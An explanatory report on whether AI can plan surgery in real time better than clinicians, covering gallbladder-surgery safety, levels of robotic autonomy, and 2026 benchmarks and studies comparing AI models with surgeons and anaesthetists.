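# Can AI Plan Surgery in Real Time Better Than Clinicians, and Where Should Humans Stay in Charge?

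## What is decided during an operation, and what doing it better would mean

Real-time surgical planning means choosing and revising the next steps of an operation while it is under way. A surgeon begins with a plan drawn from scans, blood tests and the patient's history, then changes it as the anatomy comes into view, tissue bleeds, and the patient's heart and lungs respond. An anaesthetist meanwhile makes decisions about drugs, fluids and breathing. Artificial intelligence (AI) has entered this work largely through video. Keyhole (laparoscopic) surgeons operate by watching a camera picture, and researchers have trained software to recognise organs, instruments and stages of the operation in it. Other systems predict falls in blood pressure or recommend treatment to the anaesthetist, and some robots carry out surgical steps by themselves.

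Keyhole removal of the gallbladder involves most of the decisions at issue. Surgeons in the United States perform between 750,000 and a million gallbladder removals a year, according to *Safe Cholecystectomy Multi-Society Practice Guideline* (Brunt, Deziel and colleagues, 2020). The keyhole operation also has an unusually explicit safety rule that can be used to score both people and software.

### One gallbladder

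The gallbladder is a pouch under the liver that stores bile. A short tube, the cystic duct, joins it to the main bile duct, which runs from the liver to the gut. To remove the gallbladder, the surgeon has to clip and cut the cystic duct and the small artery beside it, and leave the main duct intact.

For a patient with acute cholecystitis, an inflamed gallbladder, the plan made before surgery covers whether to operate, when, and by which route. Timing seems to matter a good deal. *The difficult laparoscopic cholecystectomy* (Abdallah, Sedky and Sedky, 2025) cites Swedish registry data in which bile duct injuries rose from 0.17% of operations on the day of admission to 0.67% at three days and 0.93% at five days or later. Patients who wait may differ from those who don't, so delay may not explain the whole rise.

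Once the camera is in, the surgeon lifts the gallbladder and clears the tissue around its neck, looking for the critical view of safety. This is the anatomical view a surgeon should reach before cutting the duct and artery. SAGES's *Strategies for Minimizing Bile Duct Injuries*, guidance from an American society of keyhole surgeons, gives three criteria:

- The triangle between the cystic duct, the duct leaving the liver and the liver's lower edge is clear of fat and fibrous tissue.
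- The lower third of the gallbladder is free of the liver.
- Two structures, and only two, enter the gallbladder.

SAGES also suggests a short pause before any clip or cut, in which the surgeon checks the view from the front and from behind.

Estimates of how often surgeons achieve the view depend on who assesses the operation. Brunt and colleagues cite series in which surgeons achieved it in 90–95% of attempts. *AI for Quality Assurance in the Operating Room* (Mascagni, Sharan and colleagues, 2026) cites video audits that found it correctly achieved in only 9–16% of operations. Some of the gap is probably due to stricter scoring by reviewers, and some to surgeons who never seriously tried for the view.

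In this patient, inflammation may have stuck the tissues together. In up to 15% of operations for acute cholecystitis, nobody can safely obtain the view, according to a review summarised by the AAST, the American trauma surgeons' association. The surgeon then has several options. One is to stop dissecting and look more closely, for instance by injecting contrast into the ducts and taking an X-ray. Another is to call a colleague. *Navigating the Impossible Gallbladder* (Rauf, Echevarria and colleagues, 2026) reports evidence that a second opinion can prevent misidentification in nearly one-fifth of difficult cases.

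Switching to open surgery lets the surgeon feel the tissue and control bleeding, but de'Angelis, Catena and colleagues (2021), in *2020 WSES guidelines for the detection and management of bile duct injury*, found insufficient evidence that it prevents duct injuries. Rauf and colleagues cite injury rates above 3% in converted operations. Surgeons convert their worst cases, so those rates are weak evidence of what would have happened if they had continued with keyhole surgery. Younger surgeons have also done less open gallbladder surgery than their seniors, which makes conversion harder for them.

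The surgeon's remaining option is to do less. In a partial removal, the surgeon takes out most of the gallbladder and leaves the part nearest the main duct. *State of the art in subtotal cholecystectomy* (Ramírez-Giraldo, Torres-Cuellar and Van-Londoño, 2023) reports that this happens in 4.00–9.38% of operations. Bile leaks are more common after partial removal (13% against 3.8% in one comparison that Rauf and colleagues describe), but doctors can usually treat them with a drain or through an endoscope. If even partial removal looks dangerous, the surgeon can drain the gallbladder, close, and operate again in 6 to 12 weeks.

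All of these have drawbacks, but they are worth it because the opposite error is much worse. In the typical accident, the surgeon mistakes the main bile duct for the cystic duct and cuts it. Bile leaks into the abdomen or backs up into the liver. The patient may need surgery to join the remaining duct to the bowel, and may live afterwards with scarring, repeated infections and liver damage. De'Angelis and colleagues report mortality of up to 3.5%, and Brunt and colleagues cite one study in which long-term mortality was more than 8.8 times the expected rate. Major injuries occur in only 0.15–0.36% of operations, but a rate of 0.3% still means at least 2,300 injured Americans a year.

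### Perceiving, judging, choosing and acting

At each of these points, the surgeon perceives (that tube is the cystic duct), judges (the view is incomplete and the dissection is getting dangerous), chooses (partial removal) and acts (places the clip, makes the cut). Judging and choosing together make up deciding. Engineers divide the work a little differently. *Performance and Capability Assessment in Surgical Subtask Automation* (Nagy and Haidegger, 2022) describes an international technical report that rates a machine's autonomy by whether it generates options, selects one, executes it and monitors the result.

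The split matters because an AI system may be good at one part and useless at the next, and because it shows where the harm starts. In an analysis of 252 bile duct injuries that Mascagni and colleagues recount, the primary cause was a visual illusion in 97% of cases and a failure of technical skill in 3%. A steadier robotic hand would have done little for most of those patients, because it would still have cut the wrong duct. Better perception looks like the obvious remedy, but a correct label on a screen helps only if the person looking at it is willing to give up a wrong belief. According to *Iatrogenic Bile Duct Injury Associated with Anomalies of the Right Hepatic Sectoral Ducts*, surgeons in that same series noticed irregularities and still did not correct themselves.

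Software that reads the camera picture can recognise only what is visible. Cosma, Molnar and colleagues (2026) point out in *Artificial Intelligence for Automated Recognition of Hepatocystic Anatomy During Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy* that this differs from knowing the full anatomy, since a duct can lie hidden under inflamed tissue.

The time available differs sharply between the four parts. Perceiving goes on continuously, as the camera moves and tissue shifts. Judging and choosing can often take minutes, because pausing a dissection does little harm while the patient is stable; SAGES sets no length for the pause it recommends. The cut takes a moment and cannot be undone, so a warning has to arrive before the scissors close to be useful. Cosma and colleagues make the same point about alerts that are accurate but late. During heavy bleeding there is no spare time, and all four parts have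 to happen almost at once.

The anaesthetist has less time to decide. If the patient's blood pressure drops soon after the surgeon inflates the abdomen with gas to make room for the instruments, the anaesthetist has to notice the drop, judge whether the gas, bleeding or the anaesthetic is responsible, choose between a drug, fluid and asking the surgeon to let some gas out, and then watch the response. *AnesTRACE* (Huang, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a set of tests for AI in anaesthesia, divides this work into perception, single decisions and repeated revision, and requires an answer within 30 seconds. It also stresses that the same change in a reading can call for different treatment in different patients, depending on what has already happened.

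The two sets of decisions overlap. Rauf and colleagues list intolerance of the gas among the reasons for switching to open surgery, and an unstable circulation as a reason to abandon the removal. An AI system that receives only the surgeon's video lacks some of the information these choices depend on.

### How much the machine does

*Medical robotics* (Yang, Cambias and colleagues, 2017) proposed a scale of six levels of autonomy that researchers still use. The Level 3 example below comes from *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots* (Lee, Baker and colleagues, 2024), and the other examples follow Yang and colleagues.

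- **Level 0, no autonomy.** A remote-controlled instrument reproduces the surgeon's hand movements on a smaller scale.
- **Level 1, robot assistance.** The surgeon steers throughout, while software-set boundaries guide or restrain the instrument.
- **Level 2, task autonomy.** The surgeon indicates where a row of stitches should go, and the robot sews it.
- **Level 3, conditional autonomy.** The machine proposes a strategy and a person selects or approves it. One orthopaedic robot plans a knee or hip operation around the patient's own anatomy, then mills the bone while the surgeon watches.
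- **Level 4, high autonomy.** The robot makes medical decisions and performs the operation under a qualified surgeon's supervision, much as a trainee does.
- **Level 5, full autonomy.** The robot performs an entire operation and needs no human.

Researchers draw the boundaries between levels differently. Lee and colleagues put remote-controlled robots at Level 1, while Yang and colleagues put them at Level 0. Of the robots cleared by the US regulator up to December 2023, Lee and colleagues placed most at Level 1 and none above Level 3. No robot has reached Level 5, according to *Toward autonomous robotic-assisted and microrobotic surgery* (2026), although robots have already carried out parts of gallbladder removal on animal organs.

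Levels of autonomy are defined by how much the machine does, and only partly by what the person does meanwhile. With a human in the loop, the machine acts only after a person approves. Under supervised autonomy, also called human on the loop, the machine acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. In gallbladder surgery, a robot with a human in the loop would identify the cystic duct, propose a clip and wait, even if the surgeon was distracted. Under supervised autonomy, the robot would place the clip without waiting, so a distracted surgeon could miss the chance to stop it if it had misidentified the duct. Safety then depends on the takeover, the moment when the supervising person takes back control, which has to happen before the duct is cut.

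One operation can contain both arrangements. At Level 2, the surgeon starts the stitching, monitors it and steps in when necessary, which is supervised autonomy for that task. At Level 3, as Yang and colleagues define it, a person approves the strategy but the robot can carry it out without close oversight, so that person does not necessarily approve each cut. The field uses these terms loosely, which can mislead readers. In the scale in Nagy and Haidegger, for example, "supervised autonomy" is the name for Level 3.

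### What "exceeds clinicians" could mean

A claim that AI plans surgery better than clinicians can mean several things, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for the others.

Whether AI does better depends on which clinicians it is compared with. If the video audits are right, software that reliably waited for the critical view would beat typical surgeons at that task by a wide margin. Beating the surgeons who reach the view nine times out of ten would be much harder. Injury counts can't readily identify the best surgeons. At an injury rate of 0.3%, someone who removes 100 gallbladders a year would expect about one major injury every three years, so any ranking would reflect luck far more than skill. Claims about the best surgeons therefore have to rest on scores.

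For a hospital deciding whether to hand a decision over to a machine, the relevant comparison is usually with surgeons who have the same software. Cosma and colleagues describe a small randomised experiment on video in which surgeons chose a safe place to cut 58% of the time without an AI map of danger zones and 90% of the time with one. A machine that scored 85% alone on such a test would score higher than the unaided surgeons but lower than the aided ones.

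Better scores may also not mean better outcomes for patients. The critical view is only an indirect measure of safety. Brunt and colleagues found no direct comparison showing that it prevents injuries better than other methods, and recommended it on expert opinion and indirect evidence. That indirect evidence includes a set of videos in which the view was achieved in none of 11 operations with a duct injury, against 72% of operations without complications. This is a good reason to seek the view, but raising the rate of critical views would not show that a system prevents injuries. The same caution applies to anaesthesia. Ahmed, Othman and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and machine learning approaches for patient safety in complex surgery*, treat a 60-patient randomised trial as the strongest evidence in their review, but that trial measured low blood pressure.

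Outcome evidence is scarce partly because trials would need so many patients. If AI halved major duct injuries from 0.3% to 0.15%, a trial would need roughly 15,600 patients in each arm, by the standard formula, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance threshold. SAGES expects that definitive studies comparing ways to prevent these injuries will probably never be done. That may be too pessimistic, because Sweden's registry records more than 90% of the country's gallbladder removals and could cover enough patients over time, though the comparison would not be randomised.

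Finally, a system can be better than surgeons on usual cases but worse on rare ones. A program that always predicted "no major injury" would be right about 99.7% of the time without helping anyone. Cosma and colleagues found that studies frequently excluded or under-represented severe inflammation, bleeding and unusual anatomy, the conditions in which a surgeon most needs help. Surgeons also perform worst in these conditions, so AI could in principle improve care most there, but we mostly cannot tell from the existing studies whether it does.

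Cosma and colleagues graded 39 reports on AI for this operation by how close each came to clinical proof. Twenty-four described only offline or internal tests, eight described tests on data from later periods or other hospitals, and six described live tests in the operating room. One followed a system after deployment and measured the quality of the critical view. None of the 39 reports showed fewer bile duct injuries.

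| Kind of evidence | Claim it can support | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| AI scored on recorded operations | AI perceives or recommends well by that score | Whether it beats any clinician |
| AI and clinicians scored on the same recordings | AI beats the average, or the best, of those clinicians at that task | Live surgery; clinicians using AI, unless the study includes them |
| Robots on dead tissue or live animals | A robot acts as well as surgeons given the same task | Human patients and their complications |
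| Live use with no comparison group | The system keeps pace with a real operation | Any claim to be better |
| Randomised trial of a process, such as blood pressure control | Clinicians with AI do better on that measure than clinicians without it | AI acting alone; injuries and deaths |
| Randomised trial counting injuries or deaths | Patients do better when clinicians have AI | AI acting alone; rare cases, unless the trial is very large |
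| Injury reports | A device can fail in a particular way | How often it fails, and whether surgeons fail less |

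## Benchmark tests of AI on surgical video and anaesthesia decisions

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions for testing many AI models, with correct answers (the reference standard) that experts have settled in advance. Three benchmark studies from 2026 cover a good part of the perception and decision-making in an operation. One tests anaesthesia decisions, and the other two test how well models interpret the surgeon's video. All three use recordings, so no model treated a patient or moved an instrument.

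### Anaesthesia decisions

AnesTRACE, which Huang and colleagues published in September 2026, draws on four public collections of operating-room records and heart ultrasound. It has three levels:

- Perceiving: 1,817 questions about monitor traces and about ultrasound pictures of the heart, taken with a probe in the patient's gullet.
- Single decisions: 493 moments at which treatment might need to change. The model reads a written summary of the patient, then predicts the next five minutes, makes a diagnosis, chooses a treatment and plans when to check again.
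- Multi-step decisions: 167 episodes with 517 decision points, or about three each. The model starts with the procedure, the time and the recent vital signs. It has to request everything else, such as which drugs are already running, and it can consult guidelines and a textbook. After each answer, it receives the next stretch of the patient's record.

An AI model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, drafted the questions and reference answers, and 11 anaesthetists corrected them. Five of the 11 had only one to three years' experience. The anaesthetists spent an average of 47 seconds on each single-decision item and 70 seconds on each multi-step one, which seems quick for judging whether a treatment plan is safe. DeepSeek-V4-Pro also took the test, and drafting the answers may have helped its score.

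A decision earns marks for being clinically correct, based on the patient's data and complete. Safety gets a separate label, so that good average marks can't hide a dangerous recommendation. The safety error rate is the share of recommendations that are seriously unsafe ("major" or "critical") under the experts' criteria. It includes omissions and harmful delays as well as dangerous treatments.

By its own count the study covers more than 30 models, though its lists contain 28 different ones. Nineteen took the decision tests, including these six:

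| Model | Single decisions: average score | Single decisions: safety error rate | Multi-step: average score | Multi-step: safety error rate | Multi-step: 95% of answers arrived within |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 92.2 | 3.4% | 82.7 | 17.5% | 74.3 s |
| Claude Fable 5 | 90.8 | 9.4% | 79.4 | 24.3% | 69.2 s |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 83.6 | 14.8% | 80.0 | 19.2% | 14.4 s |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 75.2 | 13.5% | 66.1 | 38.5% | 101.4 s |
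| Qwen3.5-27B | 73.0 | 28.6% | 69.5 | 32.5% | 34.4 s |
| Morpheus-32B (specialised in anaesthesia) | 51.3 | 56.9% | 46.2 | 66.0% | 86.9 s |

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored highest on both kinds of decision. Most models did worse at choosing a treatment than at the other single-decision tasks, but GPT-6 Astra scored 96.0 on treatment and 80.8 on predicting what would go wrong next.

The single-decision scores overstate the models' ability in one respect, because the models were given a written summary and did not have to interpret the monitor traces themselves. Huang and colleagues gave five other models the same cases as pictures of monitor traces, and all five did worse. For the small model Qwen3.5-9B, the safety error rate rose from 27.7% to 42.7%. GPT-6 Astra was not among the five, but its results on the perceiving level were uneven. It read values off a trace correctly 91.5% of the time.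 When it had to draw a box around a structure in the heart, the overlap between its box and the correct one averaged only 32% of the total area the two boxes covered.

The marks come from another small AI model, which Huang and colleagues trained on examples corrected by anaesthetists. Its safety labels agreed fairly well with anaesthetists' on multi-step answers (a rank correlation of 0.80, where 1 is perfect) but only moderately on single decisions (0.51). That check used answers from five weaker models, and only one anaesthetist rated each answer. The broad ranking of models is probably right, but the 3.4% figure is much less certain because it relies on the marking model's labels for single decisions, applied to a model far better than any in the check.

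### Why errors rise over a sequence

GPT-6 Astra's safety error rate was 3.4% in single decisions and 17.5% in multi-step cases. Huang and colleagues conclude that good individual decisions don't guarantee safe management of a whole case. That seems right, but the difference doesn't only reflect the difficulty of sequences, because the two levels also use different cases and give the model different information.

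Missing information probably explains part of the increase in errors. In the multi-step test, a model has to work out what it doesn't know and ask for it. By a rough automatic count, GPT-6 Astra obtained only about 62% of the patient facts relevant to the reference answers, compared with 90% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. DeepSeek's error rate also rose much less, from 14.8% to 19.2%. An experiment on Qwen3.5-27B is consistent with this explanation: the model made serious errors in 32.5% of decisions with all its tools, and in 54.3% when it couldn't request patient information.

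But gathering facts is not enough to prevent errors. Claude Fable 5 obtained 84% of them and its error rate still more than doubled, while a weaker model, GLM-4.7-Flash, obtained 95% and made serious errors in 71% of decisions.

The other difficulty is keeping track of what has already happened. Suppose a patient's blood pressure is low, the anaesthetist gives a drug, and three minutes later the pressure is the same. The situation is now worse because the first treatment has failed. The right response may be to look for bleeding, and a model that treats the second reading as a new, mild drop will miss this. GPT-6 Astra's mistakes fit this pattern. Among its flagged multi-step answers, half misjudged how severe the problem was and 23% left out a necessary action, compared with 3% in single decisions. Fewer than 2% proposed a wrong treatment. In the episodes flagged as a whole, the most common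 faults were inconsistency between decisions (41%) and ignoring new evidence (28%).

Memory improves consistency more than safety. When Huang and colleagues removed Qwen3.5-27B's record of its earlier advice, the model's consistency score fell from 81.6 to 67.5, but its safety error rate rose by less than three percentage points.

The chance of at least one serious error also grows with the number of decisions. If errors were independent, a rate of 3.4% per decision would lead to at least one serious error in about 10% of three-decision episodes, and a rate of 17.5% would do so in about 44%. Errors probably cluster in harder cases, so the true share is likely lower, but an operation lasting several hours involves far more than three decisions.

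### Delay

GPT-6 Astra took longer than 74.3 seconds to give one in 20 of its multi-step answers, against a target of 30 seconds. An anaesthetist working with the team suggested that target, and no patient data support it as a threshold. Typical answers were faster, but the slow ones matter because a clinician in an emergency can't know beforehand whether an answer will be slow. The measured time also excludes the seconds a person needs to read the advice and act on it.

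High quality does not seem to require this much delay. DeepSeek-V4-Pro delivered 95% of its answers within 14.4 seconds, with an average score less than three points below GPT-6 Astra's and a safety error rate less than two percentage points higher. The tolerable delay also depends on the decision. Seventy-four seconds is far too long during heavy bleeding but hardly matters when the surgeon can safely pause.

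### No score for anaesthetists

Huang and colleagues did not give these cases to anaesthetists and mark their answers by the same rules, so the results cannot show whether the models are better or worse than clinicians. If anaesthetists made serious errors in 2% of the multi-step decisions, GPT-6 Astra would be dangerous by comparison. If they made them in 20%, the model would be slightly safer than they are, and the criteria would start to look too strict.

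It may be possible to estimate a rough human baseline for safety, because many of the records show what the clinicians in those operations did, and the AI judge could label those treatments for safety. Records seldom explain the reasoning behind a treatment, so the comparison would be unfair on the other marks, but even a rough safety figure would help in interpreting 17.5%.

Huang and colleagues recommend that current models be used only to support anaesthetists, under human oversight. This is a sensible default, but the benchmark did not test it, because no anaesthetist worked with a model.

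### Reading the surgeon's video

Video is harder for general-purpose models, at least the most widely tested ones. In *How to "train" a surgeon?*, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026) pooled 11 public collections of surgical video and images into a benchmark called SurgKnowBench. The benchmark, published in November 2026, has 376,602 samples from seven kinds of operation, including gallbladder removal. Seventeen models were tested on it without extra surgical training.

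Nearly all the tasks test perception. The best model at naming the instruments in a picture, Qwen3-VL-32B, scored 26.1% on a measure called macro-F1. A program that always gave the most frequent answer would have scored 13.5%. For each instrument, F1 combines how often the model is right when it reports the instrument with how often it finds the instrument when it is there. Macro-F1 averages these scores over all instruments, so a rare instrument, such as a clip applier, counts as much as a common one, such as a grasper. No model reached 5% when it also had to name what each instrument was doing and to which tissue.

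On phase recognition, or identifying the stage an operation has reached, the best model was right 24.8% of the time, less than the 29.9% it would have scored by always naming the most common phase. The test was hard because the models saw only a single still frame, whereas a surgeon knows what happened a minute ago. A hook beside the gallbladder, for example, could appear in more than one phase. The result is still a concern for robotics, because a robot that misread the phase could start the wrong step.

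In the test on the critical view of safety, the models judged 96 clips of gallbladder surgery, shown as still images, and scored each of the view's three criteria 0, 1 or 2. Three models each got 71.2% of the scores right, the highest figure in the test, but showed no ability to tell a good view from a bad one.

Zhang and colleagues detected this with Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance:

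κ = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

Disagreements are weighted by the square of their size, so confusing 0 with 2 counts four times as much as confusing 0 with 1. The disagreement expected by chance is what would result from shuffling the model's answers at random among the 96 stretches. Shuffling makes the answers worse if they depend on what the pictures show. But it changes nothing when the model gives every stretch the same score, so observed and expected disagreement are equal, their ratio is 1, and kappa is 0. The accuracy of 71.2% only reflects how often surgeons gave the most common score.

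Qwen3-VL-32B again had the best kappa, but it was only 0.08, and the model's accuracy was 31.6%, slightly below the 32.8% for random guessing. Ranking the models by accuracy would have put three that did not use the images at the top.

GPT-4o mini and Lingshu-32B, a medical model, failed in a more dangerous way. They were right on 15.6% and 9.4% of the scores, respectively, largely because they credited surgeons with meeting criteria that the human raters had marked low. Wrongly rating the view as complete encourages the surgeon to cut, whereas surgeons would soon ignore a model that always rated it incomplete.

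These results don't measure the strongest AI systems of late 2026. The only proprietary models among the 17 were two small ones, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini from July 2024 and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 from 2025. AnesTRACE, published two months earlier, had already tested GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5. SurgKnowBench is better evidence about open-weight models, which hospitals can download and run on their own computers.

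### Giving the models a library

In the second half of their study, Zhang and colleagues examined whether models could make up for a lack of surgical training by looking things up. Their SurgAgentGym gives a model one tool that outlines the objects in a picture and another that searches a library of textbooks, guidelines, teaching videos and past cases. They tested sixteen models with it on 952 of the harder samples.

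The tools seemed to help with simple perception. Naming instruments improved for 15 of the 16 models, and recognising actions improved for all 14 open-weight ones. Some of this gain is probably an artefact of how Zhang and colleagues selected the harder samples. They chose those on which open-weight models had done worst, and when nearly every answer is wrong, almost any change to the answers looks like progress. The two proprietary models, which were not used in the selection, got worse at recognising actions. Even the best score for actions, 27.6%, was below the 30.0% a model would get by always naming the most common action.

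The critical-view task avoids this problem, because all 96 cases appear in both halves of the study. On this task the tools gave no consistent benefit, and only one of the 16 models showed a statistically significant improvement. The three criteria are of little help if a model can't detect whether the fat has been cleared. Zhang and colleagues report that a guideline passage could even override a correct reading of the image.

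### Will larger models solve it?

In a third study, *A Comparative Study in Surgical AI*, Skobelev, Fithian and colleagues (2026) argue that they won't, at least by size alone. The study tested tool detection in brain surgery through the nose. It was a March 2026 collaboration between the University of Chicago's Booth School of Business and the Surgical Data Science Collective, a nonprofit that gathers surgical video. The main dataset has 67,634 frames from 66 operations, with 31 kinds of tool. People with no clinical experience could label the tools almost perfectly after brief training.

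To get a frame right, a model had to name every tool in view and no others. The best of 19 open-weight models got 14.5% of frames right, barely above the 13.4% it would have got by always giving the most common answer. Skobelev and colleagues then trained one of the models, Gemma 3 27B, on frames from 53 of the operations and tested it on the other 13, where it got 51.1% right. A specialist detection model called YOLOv12-m, with about a thousandth as many parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), got 54.7% right.

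For the scaling test, Skobelev and colleagues kept Gemma fixed and enlarged the adapter, the add-on they were training, from 4.7 million to 2.4 billion parameters. Accuracy rose from 35.9% to 98.6% on the training operations but never reached 40% on the unseen ones. The larger adapters had mostly memorised the operations they were trained on. They conclude that some obstacles "cannot be simply 'scaled away'" with more computing power, and that the field needs more specialised surgical data.

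The narrow version of that claim is convincing, because a bigger adapter can't learn what a tool looks like without enough examples of it. One instrument, the aspirating dissector, appears in 2,319 of the test frames but only 88 of the training frames.

The broader claim that scaling general-purpose AI won't close the gap in surgical perception has much weaker support. The experiment enlarged only the adapter and held the data fixed, whereas AI companies usually scale up the whole model, the data and the training together. Training time may also have mattered, because the adapters in the scaling test had three passes through the data, while the 51.1% result came from an adapter of the largest size after ten.

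The small model, YOLOv12-m, may have beaten Gemma more because of its better labels than because of its design. It was trained on boxes drawn around each tool, while Gemma's labels only listed the tools in each frame. When Skobelev and colleagues trained another small model on the same lists, it scored 39.6%, well below Gemma.

The study's second dataset is the strongest evidence against the broad claim. On these gallbladder operations, which involve only six instruments, the trained Gemma scored 83.0% and YOLOv12-m scored 81.4%. Accuracy on unseen operations rose steadily with adapter size, up to 85.1%. Chicago Booth's account of the research, *Why AI Can't Yet Perform in the Operating Room*, says that the specialist outperformed all the larger models in the study, but this is true only of the brain surgery data.

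Some proprietary models did surprisingly well on the gallbladder videos without any surgical training. Gemini 3 Flash named exactly the right tools in 69.2% of frames and Claude Opus 4.6 in 52.4%, compared with 6.9% for untrained Gemma. GPT-5.4 scored only 32.1%, below the 34.8% for always giving the most common answer. The videos are public and may have been in some of the models' training data. Even so, these results suggest that SurgKnowBench, which draws on the same collection, would have rather different results if it included stronger models. Skobelev and colleagues could not test the proprietary models on the brain surgery videos because privacy rules kept them from sending the footage to outside companies.

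Later results are mixed. In SurgKnowBench, larger models did not reliably beat smaller ones, even within the same family. In AnesTRACE, the best proprietary model read values from traces far better than the best open-weight one (91.5% against 57.5%). It was also better at locating structures in the heart, though scores on that task were low. A late-2026 model would probably beat 69% on the gallbladder videos, but none of these studies tested such a model on them.

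General medical training seems to help less than one might expect. MedGemma, a medical version of Gemma, did worse than the original on the brain surgery tools. In AnesTRACE, the anaesthesia specialist Morpheus-32B did much worse than the general-purpose Qwen3.5-27B. The specialists that did well had been trained on the exact task in the test. They also need less computing power to run on every frame of a video, which matters for live warnings.

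Skobelev and colleagues suggest combining the two, with a general model passing precise visual work to small detectors. SurgAgentGym partly tests this idea, but its outlining tool had no surgical training. When GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 used the tool to recognise actions, it returned nothing usable in at least 90% of cases. A fair test would need detectors trained on surgery.

Even perfect tool detection would fall far short of planning an operation, because identifying a hook and a grasper does not show which duct the hook is touching. Neither video benchmark tests whether a model can choose the next step. Neeraj Mainkar, the Collective's chief technology officer, says in Chicago Booth's article that the hard part is deciding what matters for a particular patient under uncertainty.

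### When the advice changes nothing

AnesTRACE does require the model to make a choice, but that choice doesn't affect what happens to the patient. If the model recommends a drug to raise the blood pressure but the anaesthetist in the recorded operation gave fluid, the next reading shows the patient's response to the fluid. The test can't show whether the drug would have worked, and the model has to continue with a patient whose treatment it didn't choose.

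The resulting bias can go in either direction. A human anaesthetist was looking after the patient between the model's answers, so an early mistake by the model can't harm the patient and create the next problem. The rise from 3.4% to 17.5% therefore doesn't include the compounding of errors that would occur in a real operation. But a model also gets no benefit from early treatment that would have prevented a crisis, because the crisis happens anyway. The first effect is probably larger for a model that often leaves out necessary actions.

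Stored video also removes the option of getting a better view. A surgeon who is unsure about a duct can pull the gallbladder aside, clear more fat or move the camera before deciding, but the models tested had to judge the frames they received. Asking for a better view is often the right decision in gallbladder surgery, and the tests could not credit a model for asking for one.

Recordings also contain only the situations that human decisions led to. If a surgeon gave up on full removal and took out part of the gallbladder, there is no footage of what would have happened had the dissection continued. If a model advises continuing, a benchmark can only compare that advice with experts' opinions of how it would have turned out. A perfect score on such questions would show only that the model agreed with the experts, not that its judgement was better than theirs.

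## Direct comparisons of AI and clinicians on single surgical decisions

AnesTRACE had no score for anaesthetists. Other studies scored clinicians against software on the same cases, or scored clinicians on the same cases with and without software. Each covered a narrow task, such as choosing where to cut, grading a tumour or estimating how likely a patient is to die. Most used recordings, removed tissue or written case descriptions. The studies differ widely in how experienced the clinicians were and in who decided which answers were right.

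### Where to cut

One of the better experiments comes from stomach cancer surgery. In a robotic removal of the lower stomach, the surgeon removes lymph nodes along the top of the pancreas, starting by cutting the thin membrane that covers the area. A badly placed cut can injure the pancreas, which may then leak digestive juices. Ishibayashi, Inaki and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence–based anatomical recognition improves surgeon decision-making during robotic gastrectomy*, trained a model on video from 54 operations to outline the pancreas and three nearby blood vessels. Twenty fairly inexperienced surgeons then did two tasks on recordings. They had assisted in about 100 stomach removals, but half had led three or fewer.

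The first task used four operations. Each surgeon watched a clip of 10 to 15 seconds and drew the best incision line on a still image, then watched the same clip with the AI's outlines and drew a line again. Three experts rated the lines from 1 (clearly unsafe) to 5 (ideal) without knowing which were drawn with AI. With AI, the odds of an unsafe rating (1 or 2) fell by three-quarters (odds ratio 0.25, 95% confidence interval 0.15 to 0.41), and the average rating rose by 0.64 points. The share of lines rated unsafe would fall by a little less than the odds. For example, if 40% were unsafe without AI, about 14% would be unsafe with it.

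The surgeons always saw the AI view second, which weakens the comparison. By then they had studied the scene and committed to a line, and a second look without AI might also have improved it. That probably doesn't explain an effect this large, but it could explain part of it. To check for this, half the surgeons could have seen the AI version first, or a control group could have watched the plain clip twice.

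The second task had a better design. Surgeons watched videos of six other operations, half of them with AI for the first three and the other half with AI for the last three. Each surgeon stopped the video when they felt confident they had found the common hepatic artery, one of the vessels that guide the dissection. With AI they stopped 9.5 seconds sooner on average (95% confidence interval 2.2 to 16.8). Ishibayashi and colleagues call this dramatic. That seems too strong, because the surgeons always found the right artery with or without AI, and in one of the six operations they were slower with it.

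The model's outlines were not very accurate. The area shared by the model's outline and an expert's was 66% of the total area they covered for the pancreas, and only 28% for the artery. Surgeons still found the artery sooner with them. An outline of a thin vessel loses most of its overlap if it is one vessel's width to the side, but it still shows a surgeon where to look. GPT-6 Astra's average overlap of 32% on heart structures may therefore understate how useful its boxes would be to a person.

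The model in this study only outlined organs, and the surgeons decided where to cut. The results suggest that seeing the anatomy more clearly helps relatively junior surgeons make that decision. The study can't show how well the AI would choose where to cut on its own, or whether the three experts would also have drawn safer lines with its help.

Software for gallbladder surgery comes closer to making the decision. Some programs, trained on frames that surgeons coloured by hand, colour the areas where dissection is safe or dangerous. In the small randomised experiment that Cosma and colleagues describe, surgeons' safe choices rose from 58% to 90%. This is the most encouraging result for this approach, though the experiment too used video.

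Other programs grade the critical view of safety. Ahmed and colleagues describe a 2022 network that did this with a balanced accuracy of 72%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of adequate views that the software grades as adequate and the share of inadequate views that it grades as inadequate. A program that gave every view the same grade would get 50%, so this network had some ability to tell adequate views from inadequate ones, unlike the three general-purpose models with the highest accuracy in SurgKnowBench.

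Whether 72% accuracy is enough depends on whether the surgeon uses the network's answer as a warning or as permission to cut. Suppose the network is right 72% of the time on both good and poor views, and that surgeons achieve the view in 12% of operations, about the middle of the range in the video audits. In 100 operations, it would approve about 9 of the 12 good views and 25 of the 88 poor ones. Nearly three-quarters of its approvals would be wrong, so treating approval as permission to cut would be dangerous. But it would also correctly flag about 63 poor views, and if the surgeons would otherwise have cut in all of those cases, some of the warnings might prevent an injury.

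### Identifying tissue during the operation

A surgeon who finds a tumour often has to know what it is before deciding how much to remove. The usual method is a frozen section, in which a pathologist freezes a piece of the tissue, slices it and examines it under a microscope while the patient is still under anaesthetic. This takes 20 to 30 minutes or more. The definitive report, from tissue preserved in wax, comes days later. Researchers can use that report as a reference standard because it depends on neither the surgeon's opinion nor the AI's output.

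The best-known early result comes from brain surgery. In 2020, Hollon and colleagues used a laser technique to produce microscope-like pictures of fresh tissue without freezing it, and a neural network classified the tumour within 2.5 minutes. According to Ahmed and colleagues, the network was right 94.6% of the time, which matched frozen section. The gain was in speed, and the human experts were pathologists rather than surgeons.

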